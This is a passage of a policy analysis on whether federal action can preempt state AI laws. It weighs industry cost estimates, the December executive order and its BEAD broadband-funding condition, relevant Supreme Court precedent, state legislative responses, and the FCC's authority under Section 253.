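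In comments to the FTC, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that applies economics to legal questions, says that uniform federal AI policies may protect consumers and competition better than a patchwork of state rules. It argues that excessive regulation can discourage new products and weaken competition, and that badly designed rules can restrict truthful information, making it harder for consumers to learn what they are buying. ICLE also argues that markets already discipline AI companies, because users can switch to another chatbot. Google, for example, quickly revised its chatbot after the public criticized its false and ideologically charged answers.

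ICLE warns against excessive regulation by the federal government as well as by the states. A badly designed federal rule would do damage in every state at once, and no state could show that a different rule worked better. ICLE's argument therefore supports a national standard only if Congress can be trusted to write a good one.

### What the cost estimates measure

The largest figure in the debate comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), in which chief economist Trevor Wagener estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035.

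Wagener attributes $39 billion of this to cheaper government contracts. He starts with $1.3 trillion in federal spending on professional services over the decade and a CCIA finding that workers who use AI tools are 15 percent more productive. He then assumes, without offering any measurement, that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20 percent. Twenty percent of 15 percent is 3 percent, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

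The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener takes a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035, and applies the share of output that the federal government usually collects in tax, 17.3 percent. But his figure for 2035 output is 1.5 percent higher with preemption than without it. This credits the whole forecast gain to preemption and implies that AI would add nothing to growth if state laws stayed in place. Wagener himself argues only that differing state rules would push most of AI's benefits beyond the ten-year window, which is already a strong claim. If state laws prevented a tenth of the forecast gain, the lost revenue would be about $56 billion.

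In a separate article with the same purpose, Wagener put the total benefit at up to $269 billion. That estimate includes a larger saving on contracts, $65 billion, and much less new tax revenue, up to $204 billion. Such a wide gap between two estimates by the same economist suggests that the results depend mostly on the assumptions.

Crenshaw and Richards cite a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of its 2024 act. The Chamber then modeled the effect of applying Colorado's requirements nationwide. It estimated that the country could lose 92,000 jobs if AI investment by small businesses slowed by 0.17 percent. If productivity fell by 1 percent, as the institute had projected for Colorado, the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030.

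The Chamber's model estimates the cost of applying Colorado's strict rules in every state, which would itself be a national standard. If the model is right, Congress should avoid copying Colorado, but the result doesn't show whether uniform rules would cost less than fifty conflicting state laws. No one can check the projections against experience either, because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect.

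The Chamber also says that California's rules on automated decisions, together with new privacy and cybersecurity requirements, will cost a small business in the state nearly $16,000 a year. This is the closest figure to a direct compliance cost, though it covers only one state and includes more than AI. In the Chamber's survey data, 65 percent of small businesses worried about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would scale back their use of AI if faced with rules like those in Colorado and California, though they might act differently in practice.

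None of these estimates measures the cost of a patchwork. That would require comparing what a company spends to comply with, say, ten states' chatbot laws to what it would spend to comply with the strictest one alone.

In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Schneier says the complaint about a patchwork "rings hollow." Without that comparison, we can't tell from the industry's figures whether Schneier is right, and the figures don't contradict Butler's claim that there is "no evidence" that companies are unable to comply. But if the Chamber's California figure is even roughly right, state laws impose a real burden that some small firms will notice.

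The industry's estimates also leave out any benefits of the laws. Williams and Winters (2025), in *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium*, objected that the ten-year ban would have taken away rights that state legislators had given people. A full estimate would have to include the value of those rights.

### Wanting a standard and having the power to impose one

The arguments for a national standard are compatible with EPIC's view that the executive branch cannot create one alone, and many supporters of preemption share that view. Huddleston says agencies should refrain from broad regulation unless Congress has explicitly delegated the power. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), calls Congress "the only branch with the authority for broad preemption." He approved when the White House shifted its attention to Congress in March. Congress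 acted in all of Thierer's historical examples of successful preemption, which include aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety.

EPIC does not oppose every national standard. Butler told the December panel that a strong enough federal law could provide a common one.

| Who | On a single national standard | On acting without Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Wants a "minimally burdensome" one | Asks Congress for a statute, but uses agencies and lawsuits in the meantime |
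| CCIA | Wants one that applies in all 50 states | Asks Congress to enact it |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Wants one, with state consumer, privacy and discrimination laws still enforced | Says Congress has the authority and the responsibility |
| ICLE | Thinks one may serve consumers and competition better | Rejects the FTC's theory of preemption |
| Huddleston | Prefers federal rules where regulation is necessary | Says agencies need explicit delegation for broad rules |
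| Jung | Favors federal AI policy | Says only Congress can preempt broadly |
| EPIC | Would accept one that matches the strongest state protections | Says neither the president nor agencies can preempt state AI laws |

The administration comes closest to claiming that it can act alone, but in the December order Trump said it "must act with the Congress" to secure a national standard. In the meantime, he said, it would "check the most onerous and excessive laws" in the states. His position depends on existing federal law giving agencies and courts enough grounds to stop some of those laws. Apart from the disclosure standard that he told the FCC to consider, these efforts could at most remove particular state laws, leaving companies with fewer rules but no national standard.

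## Whether an executive order or a funding threat can stop state AI laws

None of the December order's nine sections cancels or suspends a state law. President Trump addressed every instruction in it to federal officials (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). Utah, for example, has required companies since 2024 to disclose when people are dealing with generative AI, and the order did not change that requirement.

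### What each section of the order does

Sections 1 and 2 of the order give its reasons and policy, sections 3 through 8 assign tasks, and section 9 contains standard legal provisos.

| Section | Who has to act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | 30 days |
| 4 | Commerce Secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and of laws the task force should look at | 90 days |
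| 5(a) | Commerce Secretary | Issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD non-deployment funds | 90 days |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Work out whether they may attach AI conditions to their discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | FCC chairman | Open a proceeding on whether to adopt a disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
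| 7 | FTC chairman | Issue a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI models | 90 days |
| 8 | Two presidential advisers | Draft a recommendation to Congress for a preemptive AI statute | None |

Section 3 is the only part of the executive order that creates anything, and the task force it creates can only sue. The order lets the task force argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment." The Attorney General can use that judgment to choose which cases the government brings, but the courts decide whether the state laws are unlawful.

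Section 4 barely defines "onerous." A law counts as onerous if it conflicts with the policy in section 2, a single sentence about sustaining American "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework." Nearly any regulation imposes some burden, so Commerce has wide discretion over which laws to name. It must at least name laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It may also name state laws it favors.

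Section 5(b) could eventually matter more than the broadband condition because it covers discretionary grants from every federal agency. A state that already had a disfavored law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant. But Trump only asked agencies to find out whether they may impose such terms.

Section 6 only requires the FCC chairman to ask whether to adopt a standard. Section 7 assumes that the FTC Act sometimes preempts state laws on truthful outputs, because it requires the FTC chairman to explain when the Act does so.

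The exceptions that the administration's defenders often mention are in section 8, and they apply only to the advisers' proposal to Congress. That proposal may not preempt lawful state rules on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Nothing in the order stops Commerce from listing a child safety law or the task force from challenging one. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, an Associated Press story (Levy, 2026), reports that the White House has said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. A state could not enforce that promise in court because, under section 9, the order gives no one any right against the government.

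### Presidential power over state law

Two Supreme Court cases strongly support Butler's claim that a president cannot eliminate state laws. The older is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman told Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and the Court ruled for them, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." Truman could cite neither, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar seizure power in 1947.

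Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in the same case. Jackson thought a president was strongest when acting with authorization from Congress, on uncertain ground when Congress had been silent, and weakest when acting against its expressed or implied will. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote removed only one badly drafted provision and otherwise left Congress silent, so it would be a stretch for states to argue that the vote puts any presidential attack on their AI laws in the weakest position. But silence doesn't help a president much, because he would still need some constitutional power of his own, and the Constitution gives the regulation of domestic commerce to Congress.

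Unlike *Youngstown*, which was about private property, *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) was about state law. Texas police had arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, without telling him he could contact his consulate, and he was later sentenced to death. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States had violated a treaty in his case and about fifty others, and that the prisoners were entitled to a review. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. Texas refused because its own rules barred Medellín from filing another petition.

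The Supreme Court sided with Texas, again six to three. It held that the treaty obligation did not bind state courts unless Congress passed a law implementing it, and that a president could not make it binding by himself. Bush had a ratified treaty, an international judgment and a real diplomatic interest, and he still could not set aside a Texas rule of procedure. A president who declared California's SB 53 void would have a weaker case, because he could rely only on his own policy.

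Butler's claim applies only to a president acting without authority from Congress. In *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974), the Court held that an executive order on labor relations in the federal workforce overrode state libel law, because Congress had given the president authority over that workforce.

Foreign affairs are the other possible exception. In 1999 California required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. President Clinton reached an agreement with Germany to handle such claims through a voluntary foundation. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down California's law, five to four, because it interfered with that foreign policy. The Court did so even though neither a statute nor the agreement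 itself expressly overrode state laws.

The administration hasn't relied on *Garamendi* in either of its two main documents on state AI laws. The December order describes a "race with adversaries" but does not list foreign affairs among the task force's grounds for suing, although the phrase "otherwise unlawful" could cover it. The March 2026 framework mentions foreign policy only as a reason for Congress to act. A wish to beat China is also much vaguer than the signed agreement with Germany in *Garamendi*. The argument would be more serious if a president agreed with another government on, for example, how to test frontier models, and a state law interfered with that agreement. Even then, *Medellín* could still be an obstacle, because the Court there described the earlier cases as covering a narrow set of circumstances, namely agreements to settle civil claims.

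None of this makes the December order unlawful. Unlike Bush's memorandum, which tried to bind state courts directly, Trump's order does not try to bind any state. It relies on pressure, which legislators first felt over broadband money.

### The broadband money at stake

Congress created BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, runs the program. Each state gets a share of the money and chooses companies to build networks where service is missing or poor.

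About $21 billion of the program's $42 billion remained after the first round of states' building plans, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, attributes the savings to changes the Trump administration made to favor the cheapest technology over fiber-optic cable.

Congress also decided how states may use money they don't need for building broadband networks. They can connect community institutions, collect data and map coverage, install equipment in apartment buildings, and run programs that help people get online. According to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026), the statute also allows "any use determined necessary" by NTIA "to facilitate the goals of the program."

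The order's condition applies only to this leftover money. Suppose a state requires health insurers to tell patients when AI helped to deny a claim. For the state to lose its leftover funds, Commerce would have to put that law on its list, and NTIA would have to issue the notice making listed states ineligible and then refuse the state's request for the money. The state would lose the programs it had planned, but companies would keep their contracts to build networks.

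New Mexico shows how much a state could lose. News From The States' *Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding* reports that the state is waiting for $293 million, about 43 percent of its BEAD total. It wants to spend the money on workforce development and on connecting places such as schools and libraries. Its broadband office is watching the December order.

### What happened to the list and the notice

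Commerce had to issue both the list and the notice by March 11, 2026. In February, NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said the agency had been trying to narrow the definition of an onerous law. Days before the deadline, NTIA said it needed more time to review comments on how states might use the leftover money, and the notice did not come out on time. Commerce had still not published its list in late April, and it is unclear whether it has since.

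Officials kept promising guidance on the leftover money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that he expected a plan within two months. On June 30 Roth told a House subcommittee that the guidance would arrive "this summer." She said there was "no final decision" on the AI notice and that the result would "comply with the law," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

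In September, NTIA announced that part of the $21 billion would pay for another round of network building. This reduces the sum that an AI condition could affect, but NTIA did not say by how much. A day later, the agency said that guidance on other uses was not coming right away, Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. By the end of the month, a bipartisan group of six senators, led by Democrat Jeanne Shaheen, was pressing for that guidance, and the AI notice had not appeared either.

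No state appears to have lost broadband money because of an AI law. NTIA has held back the leftover funds from every state, including those with few or no AI laws. In June, Levy saw no indication that the White House had withheld money or gone to court over a state's AI law. By then, however, the Justice Department had moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

The delay also makes the condition hard to challenge. A state suing in federal court would have to show how the order had injured it. Until NTIA refuses the state money because of its AI laws, the state can point only to uncertainty about its funding.

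### Whether Commerce could attach the condition

If NTIA issued the notice, a state's best argument would be that Congress never authorized it. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, made this argument to Roth at the June hearing. Congress passed the infrastructure law to connect people, she said, and "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI."

NTIA's most promising reply relies on the phrase "any use determined necessary," which appears in a list of things states can spend the money on. The phrase lets NTIA approve, for example, upgrades to emergency call systems. Deciding which laws a state may keep is a very different power, and one so important that a court would probably expect Congress to have mentioned it.

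Courts faced a similar dispute after Trump signed an executive order in January 2017 threatening to cut off federal grants to "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a president could not withhold the money without authorization from Congress. The government pointed out that the order applied only to the extent the law allowed, but the court decided that this proviso did not make the order valid, because its plain purpose was unlawful. The December order contains similar language, making states ineligible for funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

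The Second Circuit reached a different result in 2020, when it upheld immigration conditions that the Justice Department had attached to a police grant. It read the grant statute as giving the department the power to impose them. The result therefore depends heavily on the wording of each grant statute, and agencies reviewing their grants under section 5(b) could find that an AI condition is lawful in one program and unlawful in another.

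The failed moratorium is some evidence that the existing BEAD statute doesn't let NTIA attach a moratorium on state AI laws to its funding. According to Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cruz's revised text would have amended the program's requirements. NTIA could then have canceled its existing commitments to states and attached the moratorium when it committed the money again. Cruz disputed how much money this would affect, but the drafters evidently thought a new mechanism was worth adding to the statute. This is better evidence for Butler than his point about the bill's "main aim."

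Even Congress is limited in the conditions it can attach to the money it gives states. In the leading case, *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court said that a spending condition must serve the general welfare, be unambiguous, relate to the purpose of the money, and not lead states to violate the Constitution. It also said that the financial pressure must not amount to compulsion.

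The requirement of a related purpose probably explains the order's odd instruction that the notice describe how a "fragmented" set of state AI laws threatens BEAD-funded networks. The connection is weak. Young drunk drivers crash on the highways that Congress pays for, but a rule on how insurers use AI has no obvious effect on whether a rural library gets connected.

An AI condition would also surprise the states. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Court compared federal grants to contracts, which a state can accept only if it knows the terms, and said Congress may not surprise states with "retroactive" conditions after they have accepted. NTIA announced the states' BEAD allocations in 2023, more than two years before the December order, and by September 2026 almost all states had signed award agreements. The states could not have known which AI laws would cost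 them money, because Commerce was still deciding what "onerous" meant.

Coercion is the weakest objection to the funding threat. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found that Congress had coerced states by threatening to take away all their Medicaid money unless they expanded the program. That could have cost a state more than a tenth of its budget. In *Dole*, South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget. The leftover BEAD money is a one-time payment for programs that mostly do not exist yet. New Mexico would want the money but could still refuse it.

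A dispute in California may produce a ruling on NTIA's powers before the AI condition does. In late 2025 NTIA added Condition 50 to its BEAD agreements. A state that accepts the money must agree that for 14 years it will not enforce its broadband laws against any internet provider that receives some of it (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). The condition covers future laws and the providers' whole business, including networks that BEAD did not pay for.

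California's award was $1.42 billion, enough to reach 270,000 homes and businesses. In early November the state accepted the money but said it still wanted to enforce its rules (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). These include its net neutrality law, which stops providers from slowing or favoring particular internet traffic. NTIA was not persuaded (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

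Condition 50 does not concern AI, and it is much more closely connected to a broadband program than an AI condition would be. It also applies to the main award, while the AI condition would apply only to leftover funds. If California enforces its rules and NTIA tries to take the money back, a court may have to decide how far the agency can go in adding its own terms. A loss for NTIA would make an AI condition very hard to defend, though a win would not settle whether such a condition is lawful.

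### Bills that stalled or shrank

Legislators acted without waiting for a court to rule on whether the threat was lawful. The most direct intervention came in Utah, where Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required major AI companies to create safety and child protection plans, and would have protected employees who reported concerns. A House committee approved the bill 8 to 0 in January 2026.

On February 12, a White House office sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." The memo gave no legal reason or specific objection and did not mention broadband money. The Utah House never held a final vote, and the bill died in March.

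Whether the memo killed the bill depends partly on when the House set the bill aside, and accounts differ. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House did so days after the memo, on a motion by the Republican majority leader. The legislative tracker in PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* (2026) dates that step to February 5, a week before the memo. If the tracker is right, the memo at most kept the House from reviving a bill it had already set aside. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the idea.

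Some Republicans objected to the memo. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in early March that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressuring legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon AI bills.

In Louisiana, legislators dropped AI bills after an explicit threat to funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) reports that State Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, dropped a bill on insurers' use of AI after learning that it put BEAD funds at risk. Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, withdrew two bills, one restricting commercial use of AI imitations of a musician's voice or likeness and the other requiring employers to disclose their use of AI. Cox said he liked his bills, but "our rural parishes need broadband." LaRose's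 *Trump curbs state AI regs* (2026) reports that at least a third of Louisiana's nearly 20 AI bills were likewise dropped.

The order alone had not stopped Louisiana's legislators. They began filing bills in February, two months after Trump signed it, and Cox said they "started to hear the grumblings" only afterward, according to Route Fifty's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). Cox heard about the administration's opposition from the governor, Jeff Landry, and such personal contact seems to have influenced legislators more than the order's text did.

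Virginia's Democratic majority shelved more than a dozen AI bills, partly out of concern for broadband money, according to Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*. Delegate Cliff Hayes, who chairs the lower house's technology committee, had proposed a kind of certification for trusted AI providers but turned his bill into a study. He told a reporter that $1.48 billion was at stake (WHRO, 2026).

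That figure is Virginia's entire BEAD allocation, including the money for building networks, which the order's AI condition does not cover. Cox's worry about connecting rural parishes also concerns money for building networks. Both men were responding to a larger threat than the one in the order Trump signed. They may have misread it, or they may have reasonably doubted that the administration would keep to its text.

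Virginia also had reasons other than money for rejecting the bills. In an earlier WHRO report (2026), Hayes said that it is "not always the greatest thing to be first" and that some new technology needs time to settle. Some legislators may have used the threat as an excuse to drop bills they already doubted, though the sponsors of the rejected bills mainly blamed the order and the risk to broadband funding.

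The White House got bills narrowed in Tennessee and Nebraska, where Republican senators had proposed transparency rules like those in California and New York. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that White House officials spoke to lawmakers in both states, and that both bills ended up covering only chatbots. The Tennessee sponsor, Ken Yager, told a committee that he had amended his bill "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning.

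Florida's House refused to take up an AI "Bill of Rights" backed by the state's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis. The speaker, Daniel Perez, said Trump had made clear that AI regulation was a federal matter. DeSantis replied that the federal government wasn't acting.

### States that went ahead

Other states passed AI laws despite the order, and none of them seems to have faced consequences so far. Illinois' frontier model bill passed with nearly unanimous support from both parties. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent" when asked about Trump's threat.

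Connecticut went further than most states with a 2026 law that bars companion chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 unless the operator has programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behavior and gives parents tools to manage their child's use. Employers who use AI in employment matters must tell workers and applicants about it. Developers must embed data in photos, videos and other content so people can check whether AI created or altered it.

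The chatbot rules in Connecticut's law might be safe under the White House's promise about children, but the duties on employers and developers have no such protection. A Commerce official who wanted to call the law onerous could cite plenty of its provisions. Utah and Washington passed similar requirements for AI-generated content, so the White House did not get everything it wanted even in the state where it intervened most openly.

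The pressure achieved some of what Trump had no power to order. Legislators in Louisiana and Virginia dropped bills that no court had found unlawful, and several cited the broadband money as their reason. The effect is easy to overstate, because most state AI bills fail in any year and some of these would have failed anyway. The pressure also worked mainly against proposals rather than enacted laws, and mostly in states run by the president's party. California and New York kept their frontier model laws. Colorado replaced its act, but it was also facing a lawsuit.

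The missing list may have helped the administration. With a published list, a named state would have had something to challenge in court, and Cox could have seen whether a bill about musicians' voices was ever a problem. While Commerce leaves "onerous" undefined, a cautious legislator has reason to treat any AI bill as a risk to the state's broadband money.

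## Whether the Federal Communications Commission can preempt state AI laws

The FCC starts from a stronger position than the Commerce Department because Congress has given it some power to override state law. Under the Communications Act, it must preempt state and local rules that effectively prevent companies from offering telephone and similar services. In September 2025 it asked whether state AI laws might be among those rules. It has not preempted any state AI laws since, and even some people who want them gone doubt that it could.

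### When an agency can preempt state law

In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has delegated to it. The FCC had tried to control how states accounted for wear on telephone equipment when they set local rates, a matter Congress had left to the states. Two years later, in *City of New York v. FCC*, the Court let the FCC stop cities from imposing their own technical standards on cable television signals, because Congress had given the agency authority over those standards.

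*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) is closer to the dispute over AI. The FCC had repealed its net neutrality rules and tried to bar states from adopting their own. The D.C. Circuit rejected the bar, reasoning that where the FCC "lacks the authority to regulate, it equally lacks the power to preempt state law." An agency therefore can't disclaim authority over a subject and still bar states from regulating it.

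### Section 253 and the Build America proceedings

The White House raised the idea of FCC preemption in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, where it asked the agency to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with the FCC's duties. On September 30, 2025, the FCC opened two "Build America" proceedings, both mainly about the permits and fees that slow network construction.

One FCC proceeding covers wireline networks, which run through cables. The agency opened it with a notice of inquiry, which it uses to gather information without proposing rules. In one sentence of that notice, *Build America* (2025), the FCC asked whether it should consider if state laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" effectively prohibit wireline service.

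The FCC opened the wireless proceeding with a notice of proposed rulemaking, a later stage from which it can move to final rules. The notice also asked for examples of state AI rules that limit carriers' use of AI tools. *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025), from the law firm HWG LLP, notes that the FCC invited the public to "provide legal theories" for preempting such rules, which suggests it had not settled on one.

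The main candidate for a source of FCC authority to preempt state AI laws is Section 253 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996 to open local telephone monopolies to competition. Under Section 253, no state or local requirement may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any company's ability to provide a telecommunications service. Congress made exceptions for certain competitively neutral rules, including those necessary to protect public safety and welfare or consumers' rights, and for the management of public rights-of-way, such as the land under streets. If a rule violates the section, the FCC must invite public comment and then preempt the rule as far as necessary to correct the violation.

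The FCC has used this power against exclusive franchises and against rules that shielded rural telephone companies from competitors. In 2018 it also limited the fees and delays that cities could impose on small wireless antennas, and the Ninth Circuit upheld most of that order in 2020.

FCC Chairman Brendan Carr has also cited Section 332, the wireless counterpart, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws*. The FCC explained in its wireless notice that the relevant part concerns state and local regulation of the "placement, construction, and modification" of wireless facilities. It is a poor fit for most AI laws, because rules on matters such as chatbots or insurance claims have nothing to do with where a company may put a tower.

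### Industry's argument for preemption

Telephone and internet companies use AI to manage traffic, find faults and block fraudulent calls. The best argument for using Section 253 is that a state could hinder telephone service itself if it restricts those uses severely enough. This argument does not require treating AI as a telecommunications service.

INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for communications companies, urged the FCC to use its authority under Section 253. It called the proposed preemption targeted because "it does not regulate AI models writ large," according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). INCOMPAS wanted the FCC to consider state limits on AI in network management, fraud prevention and permit automation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supported the inquiry, mentioning AI that troubleshoots networks and helps them repair themselves.

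Suppose a state required a person to review every automated decision to refuse someone a service, and applied the rule to software that blocks scam calls. A carrier that blocks a million calls a day could not review each one, so it would have to switch off the filter. If the resulting flood of calls made its telephone service unworkable, the carrier would have a serious claim under Section 253 on this theory.

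But INCOMPAS's list went beyond running networks to include customer service and "workforce management," as 23 state attorneys general pointed out in their reply. A telephone company hires workers, advertises and answers complaints much as other large companies do. If an AI law raises a Section 253 question whenever it affects one of those activities, the FCC could review most AI laws that apply to business.

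### The replies to the FCC

EPIC filed its first reply on December 18, 2025, with the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and Free Press, two other advocacy groups. According to EPIC (2026), they disputed the FCC's jurisdiction, called preemption ill-advised and unpopular, and pointed to the many state AI policies and the opposition to preemption in Congress. The argument about popularity might persuade a commissioner but would not help a court decide what the Communications Act allows. EPIC made similar arguments on its own in the wireless proceeding on January 15, 2026.

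The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia made a more detailed case in *Reply Comments of the States* (2025). The group consisted of 21 Democrats and two Republicans, who represented Tennessee and Utah. Nineteen attorneys general made a similar filing in the wireless proceeding. Utah's attorney general did not join that filing, but Regulatory Oversight, a legal news site, cautions that the changes in membership may have had nothing to do with the filing's substance.

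The attorneys general argue first that AI is an "information service," which the FCC has no authority to regulate. Under the Communications Act, telecommunications means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. An ordinary telephone call fits that definition, but a chatbot doesn't because it generates new text, and a service that generates or processes information is an information service. The attorneys general cite *Mozilla* to argue that the FCC can't preempt state laws on a subject it can't regulate.

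This defeats any claim that AI is itself a telecommunications service, but it doesn't fully answer INCOMPAS. In Section 253, Congress gave the FCC a specific power to preempt, which it can use without general authority over the subject of the state rule. For example, it can preempt a city's excessive permit fee even though it has no general power to run the city's streets. A state AI law that actually shut down telephone service could also fall under Section 253.

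The attorneys general are more convincing about the effect a state law must have to be preempted. In a 1997 decision about Texas, the FCC itself asked whether a state rule would "materially inhibit or limit" a company's ability to compete. The Ninth Circuit later required an actual or effective prohibition, not just the possibility of one. The attorneys general say no one has shown that a state AI law has such an effect.

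They also object that the FCC never defined AI or named a law it might preempt, so the public could not comment properly. This matters more in the wireless proceeding, where the FCC could otherwise go straight to a final rule.

EPIC's most vivid example is less fair. EPIC warns that if the FCC could preempt state oversight of everything that uses AI, it could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of invented citations. But the FCC had asked only about laws that effectively prohibit telecommunications service, and disciplining a lawyer plainly doesn't do that.

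TechFreedom wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, but it agrees with EPIC that the FCC lacks the power to do so. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025) compare AI to farming, which the Department of Transportation can't regulate merely because trucks carry produce on highways. AI systems may send a lot of data over networks, but so does Netflix, and the FCC has long said that it doesn't regulate such companies. They leave open only the possibility that the FCC could regulate AI capable of directly damaging communications networks.

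Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a group that promotes an open internet, wrote that the question of whether the FCC can preempt state AI laws "isn't even a close call." He argued that broadband itself counts as an information service, and most AI services reach users over broadband. A state law could therefore hamper an internet provider's use of AI without affecting any telecommunications service.

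The FCC may be able to narrow that objection. In June 2026 it tentatively concluded that Section 253 applies to any network capable of carrying telecommunications, even if the provider also sells other services over it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026). If courts accept this, a company that offers telephone service and broadband over the same cables could invoke Section 253 more easily, but it would still have to prove that the state law had a prohibitive effect.

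### Could a rule on AI hiring tools prohibit telephone service?

Suppose a state requires employers to tell applicants when AI ranks their applications, and to have a person reconsider a rejection if the applicant asks. A telephone company uses AI this way to hire the technicians who install its cables. It asks the FCC to preempt the rule, arguing that the rule slows hiring and so delays work on its network.

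The company can invoke Section 253 because it provides a telecommunications service, but it would have difficulty showing that the hiring rule prohibits that service. If 1,000 rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes ten minutes, the company needs about 167 hours of extra work, which costs a little over $8,000 at $50 an hour. It would also have to pay for notices and legal advice, but these are ordinary business costs.

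Dunstan and colleagues point out that courts put the burden of proof on whoever invokes Section 253, and that the Tenth Circuit has said "not every increase in costs creates a prohibition." The court found a prohibition in that case, but Santa Fe had imposed far more than paperwork. It required companies laying conduit to install double the capacity and dedicate conduit to the city, and it charged them rent based on an appraisal.

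The company's best reply would be that small burdens add up. In 2018, the FCC found that fees that seem minor for one antenna can be prohibitive across a whole network, and the Ninth Circuit upheld its limits on fees. A national carrier could make the same argument about complying with dozens of state AI laws.

The comparison is weak, though, because cities charge permit fees directly to companies that build networks, while a hiring rule affects construction only indirectly. The company might also get less help from the courts today than in 2020, when judges still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024.

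To win, the company would need evidence that the rule kept it from hiring enough people to run or extend its telephone service, or kept a competitor out of the market. Even a complete ban on AI hiring tools would probably do neither, since telephone companies hired technicians for a century without them.

Even if the company could prove a prohibition, the state could invoke the exception for public welfare. The rule is competitively neutral because every employer has to follow it, but the state would also have to show that it was "necessary." The attorneys general object to having to justify their laws this way, and say states have good reasons for regulating AI that the exception doesn't list.

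Even if the company won, the FCC could preempt the rule only as far as necessary to correct the violation. It could exempt telephone companies, but banks and hospitals would still have to comply. Section 253 therefore can't produce the single national standard that the administration wants.

### What the FCC has done since

The FCC has adopted no rule that preempts a state AI law. In June 2026 all three commissioners approved proposed rules for wireline networks. If the rules become final, the FCC would presume that a state or city violates Section 253 when it takes more than 120 days to process a request to use its rights-of-way, and would limit most fees to the government's actual costs. None of the proposals in the FCC (2026) summary concerns AI. The wireless proceeding was still at the proposal stage in August, according to the FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory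 Actions* (2026), so whether the FCC will preempt state AI laws remains formally open there.

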